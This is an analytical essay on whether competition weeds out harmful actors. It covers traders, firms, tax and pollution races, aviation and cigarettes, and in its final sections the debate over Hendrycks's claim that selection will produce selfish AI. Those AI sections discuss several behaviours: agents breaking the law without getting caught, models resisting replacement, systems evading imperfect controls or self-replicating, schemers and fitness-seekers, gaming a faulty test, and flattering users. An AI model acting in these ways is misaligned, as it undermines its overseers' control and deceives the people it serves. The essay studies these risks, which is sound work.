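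Suppose two traders start with $100 each and bet in a pool on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. One knows the odds and always puts 60% of her money on heads and 40% on tails. The other thinks the coin is fair and splits his money equally. After each toss, they divide the pool in proportion to what each bet on the winning side.

If the first toss is heads, the $200 in the pool is divided 60 to 50, and the accurate trader has about $109. If it is tails, the division is 40 to 50 and she has about $89. She loses ground on every tail but gains more often than she loses. The ratio of her wealth to his is multiplied by 1.2 for each head and 0.8 for each tail. In ten typical tosses, with six heads and four tails, it rises to

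1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴ = 1.22

which gives her 55% of the total. The table shows her share when exactly 60% of tosses are heads, and also what happens if her rival is only half as wrong.

| Tosses | Share of accurate trader if rival expects 50% heads | Share if rival expects 55% heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 55% | 51% |
| 100 | 88% | 62% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 93% |

The accurate trader takes over in both cases, but it takes her about four times as long when her rival's error is half as large. Small mistakes are therefore hard for a market to eliminate. If each toss stands for a year of investment results, 500 tosses represent more years than any stock exchange has existed.

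Alvaro Sandroni proved a general version of this result in 2000 for complete markets, in which people can trade on every possible future event. If traders are equally patient and some have accurate beliefs, only those with accurate beliefs keep a share of the wealth in the long run. Blume and Easley extended the result to a wide class of economies with complete markets and found that a trader's survival depends on beliefs and patience, but not on attitudes to risk.

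A more accurate trader can lose out to a more patient one. If the accurate trader in the example withdraws 3% of her money after every toss to live on and her rival withdraws nothing, her share falls to about 26% after 100 tosses. It is heading toward zero even though she is still the better forecaster.

Real markets are incomplete, because nobody can buy insurance against every way their job, health or business might go wrong. Blume and Easley showed that in such markets, mistaken traders can end up richer than well-informed ones, even if they are no more patient by nature. If optimists bid up the price of an asset, a well-informed trader may sensibly decide that it is too expensive and spend the money instead. The optimists keep saving, so their share of the wealth grows over time.

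In 1990, J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed that traders who follow noise instead of facts can earn higher average returns than accurate ones, which is another reason to doubt that mistaken traders disappear. The noise traders' unpredictable moods make prices riskier, which deters accurate traders, and noise traders who are too optimistic to notice the risk collect the reward for bearing it. But Blume and Easley object that higher average returns do not guarantee survival. For example, an investment that is equally likely to gain 50% or lose 40% in a year has an average return of 5%, but someone who stakes everything on it and has one good year and one bad one is left with 90% of the original money (1.5 × 0.6).

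In 1991 the same four economists modeled whether traders with mistaken beliefs survive. Overconfident traders in the model underestimated risk, so they invested more in assets with high returns. They earned more than cautious traders with accurate beliefs and could come to own nearly all the wealth. However, the model took prices as given, so it describes how a few overconfident traders get rich better than how they take over a market. Blume and Easley point out that if mistaken traders came to dominate a real market, prices would reflect their mistakes and accurate traders might profit by betting against them.

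Brad Barber and colleagues analysed records of day traders in Taiwan and found that those who lost money were more likely to quit than those who profited, as the selection argument predicts. Yet people with a history of losses accounted for 74% of all day trading. Many took a long time to give up, and new traders kept arriving. Most also had income from outside the market, so their losses did not ruin them.

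### Why weak firms remain

The theory that growth comes from new firms and products displacing old ones has become central to economics. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for a model of this process, which economists call creative destruction. In its summary for the public, the prize committee noted that more than 10% of American companies close each year and about as many open.

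This turnover used to be faster. New firms made up about 13% of all American firms each year in the late 1970s, but about 8% by the 2010s. Ryan Decker and colleagues found in 2020 that firms had become slower to hire when they were productive and to shrink when they were not, so productivity had less effect on which firms grew. They rejected the explanation that firms had become more alike, leaving less for selection to act on, because differences in productivity had grown.

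Friedman accepted that a losing firm could survive on outside money, and many do. Ryan Banerjee and Boris Hofmann studied listed companies in 14 rich countries. They classed a company as a "zombie" if its profits did not cover its interest payments and investors rated its prospects poorly. The share of zombies rose from about 4% in the late 1980s to about 15% in 2017. Some later recovered, so a lender who keeps a weak firm alive is not always making a mistake.

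Slow replacement can also entrench early leaders. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* cites simulations by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison in which competition took a very long time to reach a stable result, and organisations with a weaker strategy often kept their place if they were established early. It also describes a model by Jerker Denrell and colleagues in which luck lasts from year to year and is occasionally extreme. In that model, the best results came increasingly from luck, and selection could even work against the most skilled firms.

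The arrival of new firms can keep discrimination from disappearing. Suppose that a new employer replaces each one that closes, and that 30% of new employers discriminate. At the closure rates in Pager's study, discriminating employers close more than twice as fast as the others, so their share falls below 30%. But it stops falling at about 15%, when as many discriminating employers open each year as close, even though they still close faster than the others.

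Forecasts that markets will eliminate losers have usually been right about the direction. Inefficient plants, prejudiced employers and mistaken traders do tend to leave sooner, though a profitable location or a habit of saving sometimes outweighs the disadvantage. The forecasts go wrong when they assume the losers have already gone. To predict how many will remain at a given date, a forecaster needs to know how much faster they leave than their competitors, how many new ones arrive and whether anyone is paying to keep them going.

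## Does competition reward the harm? Tax, pollution and air safety

A firm stays open by making money, and it can make more by letting somebody else bear a cost. A factory that pipes its waste into a river spends less than one that treats it. People who fear a "race to the bottom" think competition spreads such behaviour, because strict firms and countries lose business to lax ones until they lower their own standards.

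### A race between two countries

Suppose two countries, A and B, can each tax company profits at 30% or 20%. Each has $40 billion of profits that can't leave, such as those of its supermarkets. Another $120 billion goes to whichever country taxes less, or splits evenly if the rates are the same. The table gives the tax each country collects, in billions of dollars, with A's revenue first.

| | B taxes at 30% | B taxes at 20% |
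|---|---|---|
| A taxes at 30% | 30 and 30 | 12 and 32 |
| A taxes at 20% | 32 and 12 | 20 and 20 |

Whatever B does, A collects more at 20%. The same is true for B, so both cut their rates and collect $20 billion each, although they could have had $30 billion each.

The result depends on how much profit can move. If only $80 billion of the $200 billion could move, the first country to cut its rate would collect $28 billion instead of $30 billion, so it would have no reason to cut. Even in the original example, rates would stop falling before they reached zero, because below 7.5% a country collects more by returning to 30% and taxing only the profits that can't leave than by undercutting its rival again.

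The argument therefore holds only if the lower standard brings an advantage that outweighs its drawbacks, the harm falls on people who can't punish whoever causes it, and any agreement to keep standards up fails. Like Hardin's story about herders, it becomes a selection argument only if lax competitors outgrow strict ones, or if others copy the lax ones because they are doing well.

### Corporate tax

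The selection-pressure argument should apply well to taxes on profits, because a multinational can move profits on paper without moving a factory. In 1986 the economist Roger Gordon published a model in which a small country that can't stop capital from leaving does best not to tax it at all.

Corporate tax rates did fall. The worldwide average was about 40% in 1980, according to the Tax Foundation, an American think tank. *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026*, from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, uses a somewhat different sample and gives averages of 28.0% in 2000, 21.5% in 2019 and 21.2% in 2026.

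But few countries cut their rates to near zero. The OECD's *Statutory corporate income tax rates* shows that 114 of the 145 countries and territories it compares had lower rates in 2025 than in 2000. Most of the cuts ended between 10% and 30%, and the number of places with rates below 10% fell from 16 to 14.

Corporate tax revenue in OECD countries rose from an average of 2.4% of GDP in 1990 to 3.8% in 2023, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). The 1990 figure covers fewer countries, but the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues* also reports a rise from 2.5% to 3.5% between 2000 and 2023 in a sample of 135. Many governments removed tax reliefs when they cut rates, so the lower rate applied to more of each company's profit. Revenue might have risen further without the cuts.

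The prediction of a race to the bottom in tax counts as a partial hit under the scoring rules used for other forecasts. Tax rates fell for about four decades, as predicted, but then stopped falling well above zero.

In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum tax rate of 15% for corporate groups with annual revenue above €750 million. If a subsidiary pays only 5% in a tax haven, the haven can collect the missing ten percentage points itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can. The company gains little by booking profits in the haven, and a haven that still collects only 5% gives up money to another government. Low rates can still attract real activity, because the rules exempt some profit in proportion to payroll and physical assets.

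The tax took effect in 2024, and 中财网's *全球最低税首年增收超千亿美元 未影响就业与投资* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says that more than 60 countries and regions now apply it. The OECD estimates that it raised €79–109 billion in its first year, or 2.4–3.4% of the world's corporate tax receipts, as the radio station WDEZ reported. *Pillar 2 Revenue Intake Falls Short Of Predictions, OECD Says* (Olivo, 2026) reports that this was less than the OECD had expected. An earlier forecast, reported by Business Standard, was $220 billion a year.

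The OECD (2026) compared corporate groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it. It found that effective tax rates rose for the groups the tax covers, with no significant fall in their investment or employment. One year is too short to see whether companies will build their next factories elsewhere.

The agreement has held only in part. A deal announced in January 2026 exempts groups with American parents from the rules that let a parent's home country or third countries collect a shortfall in tax (EY, *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals*, 2026). The American government had won a promise of this exemption from its G7 allies by persuading Republicans in Congress to drop a proposed "revenge tax", according to the trade publication TTNews. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum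 Tax*, still prefer the deal to abandoning the tax.

Low-tax countries can still themselves collect the top-up from American groups. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) calls these domestic top-ups a primary way to protect each country's tax base. Ireland, where many of the largest taxpayers are American, expects €5 billion from its 15% rate next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

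The minimum tax probably isn't the main reason rates stopped falling, since the average was already steady by 2020. Some competition may have moved to tax breaks, which are harder to compare than headline rates. Breaks for research cut the effective tax rate on research investment by about 35% on average in 2025, and the OECD thinks competition for mobile patents and other intangible assets may explain some of these breaks.

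### Pollution rules

If environmental rules raise costs, dirty industries should move to countries with lax rules, which economists call pollution havens. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor found some evidence of this in 2008. Among about 130 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986, those whose pollution-control costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports from Canada and Mexico. For most industries, however, pollution control is a small part of total costs, and wages, transport and the location of customers usually matter more when a company chooses where to build.

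Lead is a clear case of harm moving abroad. In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air tenfold, which made recycling old car batteries there more expensive. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen reported in 2022 that exports of used batteries to Mexico rose sharply after the change. The health of babies born within two miles of Mexican recycling plants worsened compared with that of babies born slightly farther away.

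The broader forecast, that countries would have to accept more pollution to keep their industry, has done badly. In 2001 the World Bank economist David Wheeler found that particulate pollution had been falling in the large cities of China, Brazil and Mexico, which together received most of the foreign investment going to developing countries. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker found in 2018 that air pollution from American factories fell by 60% between 1990 and 2008 while output grew. Most of the drop came from making the same products more cleanly, and stricter regulation was the main cause.

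Some strict standards even spread to other places, which the political scientist David Vogel called the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). Federal law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the national ones. California was too large a market for carmakers to abandon, so they built cars that met its limits. Once they had paid for the cleaner technology, they had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere, and in 1990 Congress tightened the national standards to match California's.

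This upward pressure works more for products than for the way companies make them. California can test the exhaust of any car sold there, but the test doesn't measure smoke from the factory that built it. A political decision can also end the pressure. In 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked the federal permission for California's newest car rules, and California sued.

### Airlines

Airlines compete hard on price, and maintenance and training are expensive, so a simple version of the argument predicts that flying will become more dangerous. It has become much safer. In 2024 Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra published the risk of death for airline passengers worldwide:

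| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk per flight fell by a factor of about 39. Better engines, radar and navigation account for part of the drop, but airlines still had to pay for them.

The United States is a useful test because in 1978 it stopped controlling airline fares and routes but kept its safety rules. Price competition increased sharply, and the fatal accident rate kept falling. Still, the pressure on safety was real. Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable American airlines tended to have more accidents, especially if they were small.

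Hendrycks notes that deaths on American commercial flights fell by 95% in about twenty years, and credits the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve new aircraft designs and updates its rules after accidents. Boudry and Friederich also mention regulation but give more weight to customers. They point to Pan Am, whose security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy.

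Regulators probably deserve more of the credit. Passengers hear about crashes, but they can't inspect an airline's maintenance records. Barnett and Torra also found that the risk was more than 30 times higher in the most dangerous group of countries than in the safest. Airlines in both groups compete for passengers, and many fly the same models of aircraft, so passengers' desire for safety can't explain the gap. Oversight, airports and national wealth differ much more between the groups.

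### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines, and airlines began to order it in large numbers. Boeing responded by fitting larger engines to the 737, a design from the 1960s. The new engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push it down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and a faulty reading could make it force the nose down repeatedly.

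Airlines wanted to avoid the cost of retraining their pilots. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

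Competition rewarded the harm here, but only until Boeing's customers and the FAA understood the danger. After passengers had died, regulators grounded the aircraft around the world, for 20 months in the United States, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

### Nuclear power

Some early critics of nuclear power predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety. Boudry and Friederich count this as a failed prediction, because nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy. Our World in Data estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima, compared with about 25 for coal.

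That record alone is weak evidence about competition, since governments or regulated monopolies have run many of the world's reactors. The worst accident, at Chernobyl, happened in a state-run Soviet plant with no competitors. More relevant evidence comes from the United States, where price-regulated utilities sold about half the country's reactors around the turn of the century to companies that sold power in competitive markets. Catherine Hausman found in a 2014 study that safety did not get worse after the sales and improved on some measures. This may be because an owner in a competitive market loses money whenever a reactor stands idle.

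American nuclear operators also have a reason to watch each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they feared that another accident anywhere in the country could close all their plants, so they set up an institute that inspects and grades every plant. A poor grade can raise the owner's insurance premium.

### Cigarettes

Cigarette makers competed just as hard, and sold more and more of a product that killed many of their customers. American consumption rose from about 54 cigarettes per adult in 1900 to more than 4,300 in 1963. Richard Doll and colleagues followed British doctors for fifty years and found that smoking eventually killed about half of those who didn't quit.

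Nicotine sold cigarettes by making it hard to stop smoking. Tar in the same smoke caused cancer, but the cancer didn't increase sales. In 1973 a scientist at R. J. Reynolds noted that Marlboro and Kool had gained sales as their smoke became less acidic. The company believed that less acidic smoke gave smokers a stronger dose of nicotine. Marlboro's maker used ammonia compounds in its tobacco, and rivals adopted similar methods. Later research disputes whether ammonia puts more nicotine into the blood. Even so, this is close to selection by imitation, because companies copied what seemed to make the best-selling brand hard to give up.

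Smokers wanted safer cigarettes but couldn't check which ones were safer, so competition rewarded cigarettes that seemed safer. After research linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, companies competed to offer filters and later "light" cigarettes, which gave low tar readings on smoking machines. But people took deeper puffs than the machines and covered the air holes in the filters with their fingers. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute concluded that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had not benefited public health.

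Cigarette consumption began to fall after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report set out the evidence of harm. Taxes, smoking bans and limits on advertising helped reduce the share of American adults who smoke from 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022. Tobacco companies disputed the science for decades, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that they had deceived the public about it.

### Who can see the harm, and who can act

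Airline passengers and smokers both wanted to live, but flying became safer while cigarettes stayed deadly, probably because the harm from flying was easier to see and to trace to a company. A crash kills people at once, and investigators usually publish its cause. Lung cancer appears decades after the first cigarette, and no smoker can trace it to a particular brand. The 737 MAX fits this explanation too, since Boeing's advantage disappeared when the danger became obvious.

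Governments can detect a harm and still be unable to stop it if they have no power over its source. Lead is easy to measure, but American regulators had no authority over Mexican recycling plants. Governments could always see that tax havens were undercutting them, but the havens kept much of their advantage until a rule let governments collect the missing tax. The inability to detect and punish harm therefore seems to be the most important condition for a race to the bottom. However, these are a few well-known cases, and they can't show how often competition makes an industry more dangerous.

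Hendrycks argues that competition has already eroded safety in AI, because developers gave up programs with readable rules, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, for more capable systems that nobody fully understands. This is evidence of lost transparency, which is weaker than evidence of a rising number of accidents. Others who worry about an AI race cite industrial disasters such as the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people after the plant's managers had cut spending on maintenance and staff. They also often cite the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision, but this example is less convincing. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz found in 1991 that the Pinto's overall death rate was similar to that of other small cars of the time.

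Boudry and Friederich use aviation and nuclear power to argue that competition need not make a technology less safe when regulation and liability laws are strict and buyers want safety. Hendrycks also wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, so the two sides disagree less than their examples suggest. But aviation's rules came after fatal accidents (they are "written in blood", as Hendrycks notes), and AI would need its rules before the accidents happen.

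Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than reactors. Nuclear inspectors can work from a list of known failures, such as loss of coolant, while AI has far more uses and its makers often can't predict what it will do. They reply that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genetics. But breeders could usually see the traits they were selecting. When they couldn't, the results were sometimes dangerous, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

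## Applying the six questions to AI systems

People decide which AI systems to build, sell and copy, much as breeders decide which animals to breed. But AI developers also compete, and the gentlest system may not be the most profitable. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks expects competition to matter more than the developers' wishes, and fears that AI systems will behave more like wild animals than tame ones.

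### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks set out the argument in 2023 as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens people's control over which systems succeed.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. Hendrycks expects such agents to earn more and other companies to copy them. An agent that a company relies on for its daily work will also stay in use longer than one that is easy to switch off. As agents improve, people hand over more decisions, until agents are designing their own successors. Hendrycks accepts that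 worldwide coordination could remove this competition, but thinks that coordination would have to be unprecedented.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps an agent spread its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. An AI system that takes over someone's job can be selfish in this sense. The definition is so broad that it may also cover a translation program that spreads because it translates well. If it does, selection produces selfishness almost by definition, and this is no cause for alarm. To support a worrying conclusion, the premise has to be about self-serving behaviour that comes at others' expense.

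Animals often help each other, so selection doesn't rule out kindness. Hendrycks argues that the usual ways helping evolves would not protect people from advanced AI. Reciprocity, in which animals help those likely to return the favour, works only while each side has something to offer. People cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, and very capable AI systems might likewise find each other more useful than people.

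Kinship would not lead AI systems to favour people either, because the two are unrelated. Under Hamilton's rule, help that reduces the helper's own reproduction does not spread when it goes to non-relatives, however much they benefit. (Hendrycks states the rule backwards, but the conclusion holds.) AI systems may be near copies of each other, so kin selection could make them favour their own kind. Hendrycks also expects groups made up only of AI systems to outcompete groups that include people once people no longer contribute anything. Selection between groups can also make groups hostile to outsiders, as chimpanzee troops are to each other.

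These are good reasons not to expect kindness from AI systems that compete without human direction. But dogs aren't close relatives of people either, and they are friendly largely because people bred the friendly ones. Hendrycks treats the incentives that people set for AI as a promising but unreliable defence.

### Is self-serving behaviour inherited?

AI systems easily meet Lewontin's conditions. They differ, people copy some far more than others, and each version tends to resemble the last because developers reuse code, data and training methods. A forecast about self-serving behaviour also requires that the behaviour itself carry over from one version to the next and affect how often people copy a system. Hendrycks does not estimate how strongly it does either.

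Developers can copy a model exactly, but they don't have to keep its faults. Suppose customers prefer a pushy model and its developer trains the next version to be less pushy. In the Price equation, the selection term is then positive and the transmission term negative, so average pushiness could rise or fall.

Boudry and Friederich question whether AI development is Darwinian enough for conclusions from biology to apply. They use Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, copying introduces small random changes, offspring inherit from only a few parents, and nobody plans which of them survive. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so most new variation in AI comes from designers, often in large jumps. Companies also borrow ideas from each other, so one system can inherit features from many others. Boudry and Friederich think these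 differences weaken selection.

Borrowing doesn't always weaken selection, though. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that bacteria can pick up resistance genes from quite different lineages, so they don't have to wait for the right mutation. A profitable but harmful design could spread between companies in the same way.

Hendrycks also expects AI to evolve very fast, because many generations could fit into a few minutes. With a 5% advantage per generation, a variant needs about 94 generations to grow from 1% of a population to half. That takes almost 16 years if each generation is a new model released every two months, but about three months if agents copy themselves every day. A generation counts toward the 94 only if selection favors the trait in that generation. A program that rewrites itself a thousand times an hour goes through a thousand rounds of selection for self-preservation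 only if the versions that lack it keep dropping out.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest how to check whether a particular system could start to evolve. Their assessment asks whether it can:

- create new copies of itself
- pass on its prompts, memories, tools or code
- change what it passes on
- gain or lose copies because of those changes
- reach the internet, computing power or other means of acting.

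They also want developers to record which versions descend from which. Such records would let researchers measure inheritance instead of assuming it.

### Can people control which systems spread?

Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that AI systems are domesticated. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 outbred its rivals. When people control reproduction, the result depends on what they want. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems with "even a slight edge in serving us better" to multiply.

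They also argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses:

| Meaning of "natural selection" | Does it describe AI development? | Does it tend to produce selfishness? |
|---|---|---|
| Any process that meets Lewontin's conditions | Yes | Not reliably, since it includes breeding gentle dogs |
| Selection that nobody directs | Not while people choose which systems to copy | Often |

The argument holds only if the answer to both questions is "yes" in the same sense. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks sets the distinction aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Setting it aside is reasonable when asking whether selection is happening, but not when asking which traits selection will favour.

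The objection is strong, but it doesn't fully answer Hendrycks's worry. Developers may have little real choice among systems if those who pick a safer but less profitable one lose their customers. Breeders can also want something dangerous. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention fighting dogs and say that an AI weapon could be domesticated without being safe. And breeders can get a trait they never wanted. For example, choosing the hens that live longest in shared cages can favour those that peck their cage mates to death.

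*Evolvable AI*, a paper by two biologists and an AI researcher, revived the debate in *PNAS* in April 2026. In it, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control weakens. Boudry and Friederich draw a similar distinction, but Müller and colleagues are much less confident that breeding will stay safe.

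One of their reasons is that developers select for intelligence, which might help an AI system escape, whereas farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or wool, which don't help an animal escape. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent may be able to write code and use other computers. Boudry's example does support the narrower point that a greater ability to escape doesn't by itself bring any tendency to try.

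Müller and colleagues also object that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Even if the developer selected for docility, others may select for attracting attention, getting past filters or attacking computers. Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders also produced dog breeds, and that breeders' different aims make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in one direction. That seems right about the typical system, but it is less reassuring about the worst one, because more breeders make it more likely that somebody will produce something dangerous.

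### Does imperfect control select for escape?

The *PNAS* paper warns that any imperfect control over AI reproduction will favour systems that can get around it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, repeats the warning and recommends that human control be "absolute and complete".

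The strength of the effect depends on what share of self-serving systems the control removes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that self-serving systems would leave 5% more copies than honest ones, but tests catch and remove half of them in each generation. Their fitness relative to honest systems is then 1.05 × 0.5, or about 0.53, and they soon die out. Catching only 5% of them would also stop them spreading, since 1.05 × 0.95 is slightly below 1.

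Now suppose a self-serving variant appears that the tests never catch. It leaves twice as many copies as the self-serving systems the tests catch, but only 5% more than honest systems. If it starts as one system in a million, it needs about 283 generations to reach half the population. Tests that spare honest systems therefore don't give evasive systems a large advantage over honest ones.

The comparison with antibiotics fits better if AI systems are already copying themselves and people try to delete them all. Being honest then doesn't protect a system from deletion, so the systems that remain are mostly those that were hardest to find. The warning is therefore stronger for systems that have escaped than for those still being tested.

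In a July 2026 commentary in *PNAS*, Boudry accepted that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but called the estimate of how close it is "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even under human control. People can judge a very complex system only by how it behaves, and tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

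If a system fails once in a million uses, 10,000 test runs have only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, while 100 million real uses would produce about 100 failures. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million runs without a failure, under conditions that resemble real use.

Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* repeats the point that breeders did not understand genetics either. But a farmer's mistake usually affected a few herds or fields, while a flaw in a popular model is present in every copy.

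Still, a rare failure isn't itself an example of selection, because competition won't make a fault more common if the fault has no effect on how many copies a system leaves. The failure that matters most for the evolutionary argument is one that lets a system start copying itself, because people then lose control of selection. Müller and colleagues point to experiments in which AI systems have already copied themselves, and say this makes evolution possible but isn't yet evolution.

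The reply also appeals to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection against irreversible harm. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm, and gives the example of nuclear power, where exaggerated fears led to more deaths from air pollution. This part of the dispute is about what to do under uncertainty and provides no evidence about how likely the danger is.

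### What if nobody controls reproduction?

Both sides accept that AI systems would be dangerous if they reproduced and varied without human control. Hendrycks fears this outcome, Boudry and Friederich agree that it could threaten human societies, and Boudry supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Such systems could do harm without being smarter than people, just as the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects. They would also be hard to eradicate. Boudry notes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated.

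They disagree about how near this is and how it would end. Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. But Boudry and Friederich list most computer viruses as doubtful cases of Darwinian evolution because they don't vary when they copy themselves, so decades of dealing with them provide little evidence about programs that do vary. Boudry is also reassured by the idea that viruses often become less lethal. The rabbit virus in Australia became less lethal at first, but then evolved to be more lethal as rabbits became resistant.

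A reader of Boudry's essay made a better case for optimism. Feral dogs are still much friendlier to people than wolves, because they descend from animals that people bred. AI systems that escaped would probably also keep many of the habits that people had selected, at least for a while. How long they kept them would depend on how fast the systems varied and on whether those habits reduced how many copies they made.

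Selection among AI systems could be deliberate even if humans did not control their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich suggest that advanced AI systems might plan their own evolution, as breeders plan that of animals and plants. The outcome would then depend on what those systems were trying to achieve, and past cases of natural selection would be a poor guide to it.

### Which unit would selection act on?

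Hendrycks applies selection sometimes to companies that compete for customers and sometimes to AI agents that compete for use, and what is good for one can be bad for the other. A model that resists replacement may last longer, but it costs its owner money whenever a better model is available. Competition between models would favour this resistance, while competition between companies would favour owners who avoided or removed it. As with selfish animals in groups, the result depends on how much the models differ from each other, how much the companies do, and how quickly the unsuccessful ones of each kind disappear.

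Developers often run thousands of copies of one model and replace them all together, much as Muir kept or rejected whole families of hens. A copy then can't outlast the others by gaining at their expense, which should discourage conflict between copies. This doesn't guarantee that they will treat people well, and copies that work well together could be harder to stop if they caused harm.

Boudry quotes the AI writer Eric Drexler, who says selection in AI development acts on systems' parts and training methods, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". Units smaller than a whole system can also spread. For example, users may copy a prompt because it holds people's attention, even if this doesn't benefit the model that runs it. Such a prompt would be more like a chain letter than an animal trying to survive.

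The selection criterion matters as much as the unit of selection. Wade selected groups of beetles for small population size and got groups that ate more of their young. A company that keeps whichever AI system earns the most may get one that serves its customers well or one that cheats them without their noticing. Selecting among entire systems does not rule out cheating unless someone measures how customers fare.

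### Would selection produce selfish motives?

The behavioural selection model, developed at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains how training can favour a motive without determining which motive an AI system ends up with. In reinforcement learning, a training program scores the system's behaviour and strengthens the internal patterns that led to high scores. Developers then decide whether to deploy the system. This process favours a motive if the behaviour it causes gives that motive more influence in the finished system.

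Suppose a coding model has to pass ten tests, one of which contains a mistake. A model that aims to write correct code passes nine, while a model that aims to pass tests passes all ten by writing code to suit the faulty test. Training therefore favours the aim of passing tests over the aim the developers intended.

Several other motives would lead a model to pass all ten. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* divides such models into three main groups. "Fitness-seekers" want high reward or something else close to being selected. "Schemers" want to be selected because it would help them get something else later, such as power. Models in the third group have a mixture of narrower habits that together happen to score well.

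Developers might tell some of these motives apart with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer a model control of its own training in a sealed environment. The table shows what each motive would probably lead to.

| What the model is after | In training | In an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| High reward on the current task | Scores highly | Gives itself the maximum reward |
| Influence over how the finished system behaves | Scores highly | Holds back, so that developers will use it |
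| A long-term aim that requires power | Scores highly | Probably holds back for the same reason |
| Nothing in particular, only habits that suit the training | Scores highly | Depends on the habits |

The test works only if the model believes the offer. Models may also hold back because they don't want the reward, so good behaviour in this test is weak evidence about motive.

Which motive an AI system ends up with depends on more than how well each motive scores. A single aim that applies everywhere may be easier to learn than many separate habits, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. But a schemer has to work out each time that scoring well serves its long-term aim. If that extra reasoning never makes a difference in training, it may fade and leave a system that simply aims to score well. The outcome also depends on what the system learned from human text before reinforcement learning,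 and training may stop before the best-scoring motive becomes dominant. The sizes of these effects are unknown, so the selection model is more useful for listing possibilities than for calculating their probabilities. It also leaves out how a capable system might change its aims by reflecting on them or by learning while in use.

The behavioural selection model does help answer one objection to stories about deception. Boudry and Friederich argue that a system which hides its selfishness to avoid rejection must already be selfish, so the story can't explain how it became selfish. The model avoids this circularity by allowing a selfish aim to arise early in training for some other reason and survive because it led to good scores. But selection would then have preserved the aim without creating it, so a forecaster still needs a reason to expect a selfish aim rather than a harmless one.

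Boudry thinks current AI systems have no drives, only narrow targets, and would sit idle until someone gave them a task. That offers little reassurance about agents that work for hours on one instruction and choose many of the steps themselves. But Boudry is right that carrying out a task is not the same as wanting to survive.

An AI system may spread because it cares about people. Selection gave human parents a real love of their children, because children whose parents loved them were more likely to survive. If people keep and recommend the AI systems that look after them best, then a system that aims at their welfare can outcompete one that doesn't. Hendrycks would answer that a system can also win users by only seeming helpful, for instance by telling them what they want to hear. Where users can't tell the two kinds of system apart, selection favours neither.

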